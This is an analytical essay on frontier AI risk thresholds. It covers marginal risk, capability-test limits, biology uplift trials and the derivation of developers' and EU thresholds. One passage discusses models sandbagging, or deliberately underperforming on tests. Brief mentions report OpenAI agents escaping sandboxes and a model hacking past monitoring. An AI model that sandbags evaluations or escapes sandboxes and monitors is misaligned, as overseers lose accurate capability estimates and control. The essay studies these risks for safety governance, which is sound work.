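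If each company compares its new model's risk with that of models already available, the total risk can grow without any company exceeding a limit. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and five companies in turn release a model that raises the existing risk by 20%, an increase each considers tolerable. After five releases, the chance is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times what it was, and after ten it is more than six times as high.

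Marginal risk can be zero for every company even when the companies together cause a serious problem. If an attacker has a 2% chance of success with either of two companies' models and a 1% chance with neither, withdrawing one model changes nothing, because the attacker will use the other. Both companies can truthfully report that their model adds no risk, although the two models together have doubled the attacker's chance of success.

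Anthropic's February report addresses this problem by also considering how high the risk would be if all developers had similar models and practices. It calls this the "absolute" risk, as distinct from the marginal risk. In the example, this second comparison would reveal the doubling. But Anthropic's policy also uses "absolute risk" for the part of a threat that remains after the company's own safeguards. The two quantities can differ greatly, so readers have to check which one a rating describes.

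A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents the gradual drift, because a model isn't rated as less risky when its competitors are equally dangerous. But to measure uplift against the tools of 2021, testers would need a comparison group that worked without today's AI, including the AI built into search engines. A large uplift over 2021 also doesn't show that withholding one model now would make anybody safer.

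The exemption in the EU Code is a test of marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's commitment to protect a model from theft if somebody else has already published a more capable one for download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it means that one company can reduce the security duties of many others by publishing its weights.

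Anthropic has restricted its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it judges that risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its judgement, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. These rules make it harder for the company to use the argument unnoticed, but they don't set a fixed baseline for the comparison.

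### The reasons for naming no level

Anthropic says it dropped its earlier promise mainly because of competition. Competition explains why a company might refuse to keep to a limit its rivals ignore, but not why it doesn't name one. Anthropic could publish the yearly probability of catastrophe it would accept if every developer had to meet the same standard, and report how its own models compare. It already publishes qualitative recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

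The company also argues that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a risk threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will be enough. This is a good reason to leave the methods unspecified, but a weaker reason to leave the risk limit unspecified, because a limit can be set before there is a reliable way to measure against it, as Starr's was for nuclear plants.

Anthropic is closer to its critics than the dispute suggests on who should decide what risk is acceptable. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. He writes that risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", though he doesn't give a figure. He also writes that Anthropic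 would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A company can pause releases without setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the company is also free to decide when to resume. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who should be able to learn far more about the remaining risk than the public can, but will still have no published level of acceptable risk to compare it with.

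## What a capability test result does and does not support

Anyone who judges a model's remaining risk, whether an embedded evaluator or the company's own staff, has to start from its test results. How much they can conclude depends heavily on whether the score was low or high.

### Why a low score supports more than a high one

Testers can't measure the harm they are worried about. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with a model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use a substitute, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

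If testers elicited a model's best performance and it still did badly on the multiple-choice test, they can conclude that it does not yet have the knowledge to coach an amateur through the real work. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can coach, because coaching takes more than answering questions. Even a model that coaches well causes harm this way only if somebody wants a weapon, gets past the developer's safeguards, obtains the materials, succeeds in the laboratory and evades the police. A test showing that one of these conditions is met provides no evidence about the others.

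*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes this asymmetry to Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR. The vocabulary is awkward because a model "passes" a dangerous-capability test when it shows it can do something dangerous, so failing is the reassuring result.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that failing some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. To establish that, the company also considers red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and more expensive tests by outside organisations.

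The asymmetry depends on the test being easier than the real task. If novices regularly made a harmless virus in a real laboratory with a model's help, and novices without it never did, that would be strong evidence that the model could also help with a dangerous one. But a model that failed such a demanding test might still be able to help with part of the work. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, described in April 2026, it asked people with biology doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings. This result supports the company's conclusion that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but provides little evidence about known ones.

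### Getting the best out of a model

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), both of MIRI, argue that testers can never be sure they have. Completing a task gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt or the wrong tools, so it doesn't give an upper bound.

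Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. In one test it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is less severe for misuse by people than for models acting on their own. To assess misuse, testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker would, not find the absolute limit of its ability. They have some advantages over attackers because they can use a version without trained refusals and train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

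A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. Further training on worked examples may bring out the hidden skill, but people can't supply examples of an attack method nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that developers will get a warning from weaker "precursor" abilities, because these could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones.

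Later work largely accepts that test results are lower bounds and considers how developers should respond. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that results are still useful if decision-makers treat them as lower bounds and add a conservative margin. OpenAI now treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Neither document specifies how big the margin should be, and the GPT-4 Turbo example suggests it may have to be very big.

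Anthropic tried to reduce the problem with Mythos Preview by running automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reporting the highest score. It still found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

Barnett and Thiergart's objection is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. Specialists testing an unrestricted model should get more out of it than an amateur using the public version, so a low score is fairly good evidence about what amateurs can do with it. It is much weaker evidence about what a government's weapons programme could do, or thousands of agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

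### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Until recently, developers could put these difficulties aside because their models scored low. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes developers as relying mainly on "inability arguments", which hold that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

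In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

Harder questions would help only a little. A developer could write some that its model fails, but an attacker making a known weapon may not need to know the answers. By April, Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company had to rely more on performance trends, which it calls very noisy, and on staff's impressions of the model, which it calls subjective. It found it hard to be confident about whether any model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons.

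When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it could apply the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but saying that a model may have crossed one turned out to be a weak argument for that. A capability threshold can therefore trigger one company's precautions without convincing anyone else.

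Anthropic also supported what it calls "an extensive wet-lab trial" (one in a working biology laboratory), but found the results ambiguous too. It doesn't name the trial, but it was probably the one run by Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, which had published its results six days earlier. Participants in Active Site's trial used Anthropic's models, among others, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to.

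### What people achieve with the same models

Active Site's study was an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as the ratio of the two groups' success rates. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 25% with it, the uplift is 5. The paper also recommends testing the model alone to find out whether the person contributes anything.

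*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of novices working only on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had non-experts write attack plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, which Beam's developer used in deciding how much risk the model's release would add.

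| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, assigned at random | Eight weeks of laboratory work modelling how to make a virus from its genetic sequence | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, only some assigned at random | Eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks | Internet without AI | Accuracy of just over 17% with AI and about 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
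| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts in three groups | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Ordinary web search | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices, ten in each group | A written plan for reconstructing a virus | Kimi K3, another AI model | Not statistically significant |

In the Active Site trial, the novices had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, including o3, which had beaten 94% of the virologists. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

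These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. So the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, and some results suggest they helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

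In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with no benefit or a doubling, but a fivefold increase looks unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. They recommend testing whether the uplift is below a limit set beforehand, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 if that limit is fivefold but not if it is twofold, so an uplift trial needs an acceptance criterion as much as a risk estimate does.

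Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects with several of the same models. On a set of virology questions, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, and experts using only the internet scored 22%. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while accuracy rose by a smaller factor of roughly three and a half. Most of the question sets relied on just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47 typically did one coding task each.

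The study is useful because it includes the models' own scores. On questions about molecular biology, models working alone scored 49% and novices using them scored only 25%, so the novices had access to better answers than they gave. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, the novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found the questions online, so this second result isn't clear evidence that a person can get more out of a model than a test of the model alone would show.

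The same generation of models gave novices a large advantage in on-screen tasks and little or none in laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

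Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a second explanation, that the models gave bad advice. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56 as having started correctly.

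Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is probably too high. The reanalysis still matters to anyone using the trial today because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A lack of manual skill would protect the public for longer than bad advice that the next model corrects.

Gupta and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can score highly without making its user more capable. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some worked without it, and some used it only to revise a plan they had made without it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. They rated the model's instructions as at least expert level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The Amazon team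 then added safeguards in that area and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the criteria.

A finding of no material uplift does not rule out some uplift, however, because "material" was a demanding standard. An improvement had to be at least a tenth of the scale, appear in both new and revised plans, and remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when researchers compare many things at once. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and that in safety research missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The revised chemical plans did improve in some operational respects.

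The Beam trial is too small to support much. With ten people in each group, even two successes in one group and six in the other wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. Its comparison group also used AI, so it could test only whether Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3. If both models helped novices a great deal, the trial would show no difference.

### The price of a better test

An uplift trial comes much closer than a quiz to measuring the feared event, but it takes so long that its result may be out of date. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, says four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial itself. Anthropic made the same complaint about the trial it supported.

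Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. He thinks too few people can organise such work, and proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each model in between.

This would mean releasing some models before anyone knew how much they helped novices. Righetti accepts this if the developer can tighten the safeguards later and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. The approach wouldn't work for models with downloadable weights. He also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because classifiers can take months to develop.

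Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. The idea is sensible, but estimating that relationship would require many trials, and so far there has been only one large trial in a laboratory. High benchmark scores would have been a poor guide to its result.

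Trials can also understate or overstate what a real attacker could do with AI. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined attacker might practise for months. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't.

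### Severity, exposure and likelihood

The engineers' second premise is right about any single test, but some tests provide part of the answer.

| Kind of test | Severity | Exposure | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the model | Which weapons it knows about | Nothing | A low score makes one route to harm unlikely; a high score leaves it open |
| Plans that experts grade | Experts' opinion of what a plan could do | Whether non-experts can produce a usable plan | Experts' opinion of whether it would work |
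| Laboratory trial with people | Little, because the researchers choose the task | Whether novices, or only specialists, can use the help | Success at the tested steps, with and without the model |
| Test of the released product | Little | How easily users get past the safeguards | How often the model gives harmful help in that setting |

Testers mostly choose the severity of the harm themselves. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, told most of their participants to plan for at least 100 casualties. Their results show whether the plans improved, but not how many people a successful attack would kill.

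No test can measure how many people want to carry out an attack, but a trial can help estimate exposure by showing how much skill an attacker would need. A model that helps novices is useful to far more people than one that helps only specialists. The public product's safeguards also affect exposure. Zhang and colleagues report that 90% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past these safeguards. That figure is worrying, but some of those participants may have met refusals without mentioning them.

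Trials mainly help to estimate one part of likelihood, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Experts consulted by Gupta and colleagues put the average chance of mass casualties at 21% for radiological plans made with AI and 2.6% for biological ones. These estimates are conditional on somebody trying to carry out the plan, and they are opinions, because nobody carried one out. Anthropic also says that real-world risk is hard to work out from measured uplift because of practical skill, operational constraints and the difficulty of getting materials.

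Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about the Active Site trial, the largest of its kind. Respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. Before learning the results, the typical respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the results. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so respondents disagreed about the risk far more than the typical estimate changed after the trial.

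## Where the threshold numbers come from

A company has to set its capability thresholds even when experts' estimates of the risk differ 200-fold. The engineers' fourth premise is that nobody can trace these thresholds back to an acceptable level of risk. We can test this premise by looking for the reasoning behind each published number.

### Following a requirement in both directions

In the earlier pressure vessel example, anyone could trace the shutdown system's limit of 1 failure in 2,000 demands back to a hazard and an acceptable risk. Engineers also trace a requirement forwards, to a test that somebody can carry out.

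Suppose a pressure vessel is safe up to 20 bar, and the pressure rises by half a bar per second if the supply runs out of control. The valve that shuts off the supply takes four seconds to close, which adds 2 bar, so it has to start closing by 18 bar. The sensor may read up to half a bar too low, so the engineers set the valve to start closing when the sensor reads 17.5 bar. Once a year, a technician raises the pressure at the sensor to 17.5 bar and checks that the valve closes within four seconds. If it takes six, the pressure in the vessel could reach 21 bar. The records show which hazard this affects and why it matters.

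An AI developer needs two links like these. The first connects the harm it would tolerate to a capability threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons. The second connects that threshold to a pass mark on a particular test, such as 0.80 on a virology task. A company can have one without the other. If a score of 0.80 reliably meant that a biology graduate could make a weapon with the model's help, the pass mark would be sound, but CB-1 could still be too high or too low for the risk society will accept.

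### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains two numbers. A model would reach it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of 5. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it sees AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to.

The doubling counts only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

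Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together make a 9-fold scale-up. A year at double the rate therefore brings an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

Anthropic says it has this threshold because AI that speeds up AI research could make many other threats develop very quickly. It wants to catch the beginning of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems ever faster, and admits that it has found this difficult to define in practice. It doesn't explain why the figure is two rather than one and a half or three.

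OpenAI chose a different number for much the same danger. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal pace would be a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times, in a year. A company progressing at three times the normal pace would have passed Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also counts a superhuman AI researcher as reaching Critical, which could happen sooner. It may have set a higher bar because the consequence is harsher, as its guideline at Critical is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose a fifth, either.

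Anthropic's figure was also unclear at first. The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers could have taken this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. In April it clarified that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how far apart the two readings are. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, an 81-fold scale-up would require algorithms to improve 27-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, which is three times the normal pace because 27 is 3³. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace with the same computing power requires researchers to work 3² = 9 times as fast. One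 reading therefore requires researchers' productivity to double, while the other requires it to increase ninefold. If Anthropic had derived its figure from a particular harm, the derivation would have settled which quantity it meant.

The exact figure became important this autumn. In August Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives about a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. It is hard to imagine a danger that would arise only between those two rates.

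The measurement is also much less precise than the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the pace at about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the same example, that interval runs from a 17-fold scale-up to a 729-fold one. Outsiders can't narrow it much because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

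On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But some of Anthropic's obligations apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross this threshold. For example, it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. Because the 10 November finding was about the company's progress rather than a single model, it is unclear whether it triggers this duty. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

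The cost limit has received less attention. Suppose Anthropic's researchers and engineers cost $1 billion a year. Models that did all their work for $4.9 billion would meet the threshold, and models that did it for $5.1 billion would not. Anthropic sets a limit because the models should be available "at competitive costs". That makes sense, since a company is unlikely to use a substitute it can't afford. But it doesn't explain why the limit is five times the human cost, and a company in a hurry might pay ten times the human cost for models that can work around the clock.

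### Pass marks for biology

The easiest to justify of Anthropic's pass marks for Mythos 5.1 is 0.221 on virology questions with images, which is the human experts' average. A model that scores higher answers such questions better than a typical expert. But CB-1 concerns how much the model helps someone with an undergraduate degree, and in the Active Site trial, novices with access to an expert-level model completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without AI. An expert-level score is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached CB-1. The pass mark of 0.80 on the longer tasks doesn't follow from the definition of CB-1 either.

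Anthropic specified its tests in advance until October 2024, when it began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from the thresholds instead. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are fair reasons, but the change lets staff decide how much a score counts after they have seen it.

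In a test of harmful manipulation, Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but Anthropic could have known about the simulated people before it ran the test and decided then what a score in that range would mean.

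Anthropic has also withdrawn a number that it couldn't support. Its first policy included a safety buffer equal to a sixfold scale-up, to keep a model from crossing a threshold unnoticed between tests. A year later, the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It then removed the figure.

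In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It candidly explained that it had originally included the ability partly to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats.

Other thresholds are partly connected to harm. In a footnote to its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic specifies weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It also describes the attackers it has in mind, such as a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. In engineering terms, Anthropic gives a severity and part of an exposure estimate. It doesn't give a likelihood, so it has not justified drawing the line at this level of ability.

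OpenAI's table of thresholds contains no test scores, but the company starts from a stated level of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as an example of severe harm. The older figure for deaths is at least 40 times the newer one, and the older figure for damage is at least 200 times the newer one. Yet the two higher biological tiers in the newer document describe almost the same abilities as High and Critical in the older one.

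If OpenAI had worked out the thresholds from the harm, such a large change should have moved them, or at least prompted an explanation. OpenAI could justify keeping them by explaining that a model that helps novices to make biological weapons might enable attacks on either scale, so the same threshold could suit both definitions.

### The EU's limit on training

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that is much easier to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. Legislators chose this measure because the amount of computation is a rough indicator of what a model can do. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

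A compute threshold is clear because a developer can count or estimate the operations before training finishes. But as algorithms improve, a model needs fewer operations to reach the same abilities. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations this year will need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. A model with the same abilities would then fall well below the threshold, so the threshold would become looser even if nobody decided to change it.

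This matters less for the strongest models, whose developers use far more computation than the limit, and the Commission can designate smaller models that the limit misses. The limit is a reasonable way to decide which developers must carry out a risk assessment, but it would be a poor way to decide which models are safe, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in their abilities, safeguards and users.

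### Thresholds for cyberattacks

Companies' thresholds for cyberattacks can be compared directly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wording three developers use. The table paraphrases that wording and adds the consequences given in the companies' own documents.

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks | What the developer does there |
|---|---|---|
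| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Adds safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
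| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Reviews a safety case before an external launch |
| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Decides on cyber safeguards outside the policy |

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

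Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what the engineers want, because "expected harm" combines probability and severity. If the company said how much expected harm counts as severe, others could begin to check whether the threshold was set correctly. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which introduces version 3.0, gives no figure. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" capability levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

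It also uses an alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to a passage from its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' documents. Such a warning is good engineering practice, like the pressure vessel's shutdown system that reacts at 17.5 bar. In the vessel, however, the gap between warning and danger follows from how fast the pressure rises and how long the valve takes to close. For an AI model, the gap would have to depend on how fast cyber skills are improving and how long the company needs to prepare its safeguards.

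Anthropic never set a firm cyber threshold. In version 2.2 of its policy, it described abilities that might pose serious risks, such as developing complex malware, but wrote that the exact threshold and necessary safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, and Anterola and colleagues criticise the company for doing so without resolving the question.

Anthropic still acts on cyber risks after the removal. It tests its models' hacking skills, and Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block risky requests. It withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of a separate judgement about cyber risk, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which requires tiers for cyber offence, so its separate compliance framework should contain some. But its best-known policy has no cyber threshold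 for anyone to trace or challenge.

One possible justification for leaving cyberattacks out of the core threats is that they are rarely catastrophic enough for the policy, which concentrates on the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he understands this argument but finds the omission odd. It may be a mistake because, as OpenAI's framework suggests, a model that can hack past monitoring or out of a sandbox could prevent the company from tracking every other risk. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes in July, so a developer has reason to set a cyber threshold even if it worries only about larger disasters.

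### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, looked for such gaps more systematically. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each score.

The criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To do well on risk analysis, a company should state the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then set pairs of measurable thresholds, so that when an indicator of risk reaches one level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another. Finally, it should use a risk model to show that each pair keeps the remaining risk below the accepted level. Engineers followed similar steps for the pressure vessel.

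Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

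A company that copied its competitors' best practices would score lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers acceptable risk and thresholds. Copying could greatly improve its governance but would help much less with explaining its thresholds, because no company in the industry explained them well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, numerical or otherwise.

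SaferAI suggests that governance scores better because companies can borrow from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still developing. That probably explains part of the difference, but a company doesn't need a new method to write down why it chose a number.

The scores are better evidence of a weakness shared across the industry in 2025 than of how any company ranks today. SaferAI graded companies against an approach to risk management that one of the study's authors had helped propose, so a company that preferred a different approach would lose marks. SaferAI scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledges that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks since.

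The weakness also has legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but SaferAI notes that it's unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises strong safeguards once a model could cause "severe" harm, a prosecutor would first have to establish what the company meant.

### What a documented judgement would contain

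Developers can reply that older industries also chose their first limits by judgement. Starr based his limit for nuclear plants on a rough comparison with the risks of everyday life, and he could not have confirmed it by calculation. A threshold may be a good one even if nobody can trace where it came from. Doubling the pace of AI progress is a big change, and it might be sensible for a company to become more careful at that point.

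This reply refutes the strictest version of the fourth premise, which would require every number to follow from a calculation, but it doesn't justify leaving out the reasons for a number. Because Starr explained his comparison, other engineers could argue that people accept more risk from driving than they should from a reactor. Nobody can challenge Anthropic's factor of two in this way, because Anthropic didn't explain it.

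A record of the judgement would be enough to start that argument. The table lists what the record might contain and how much Anthropic has published about the pace of progress in its automated-research threshold.

| What the record would contain | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| The harm that the threshold guards against | Threats to international security and the balance of power that develop very quickly |
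| How much of that risk is tolerable | No level |
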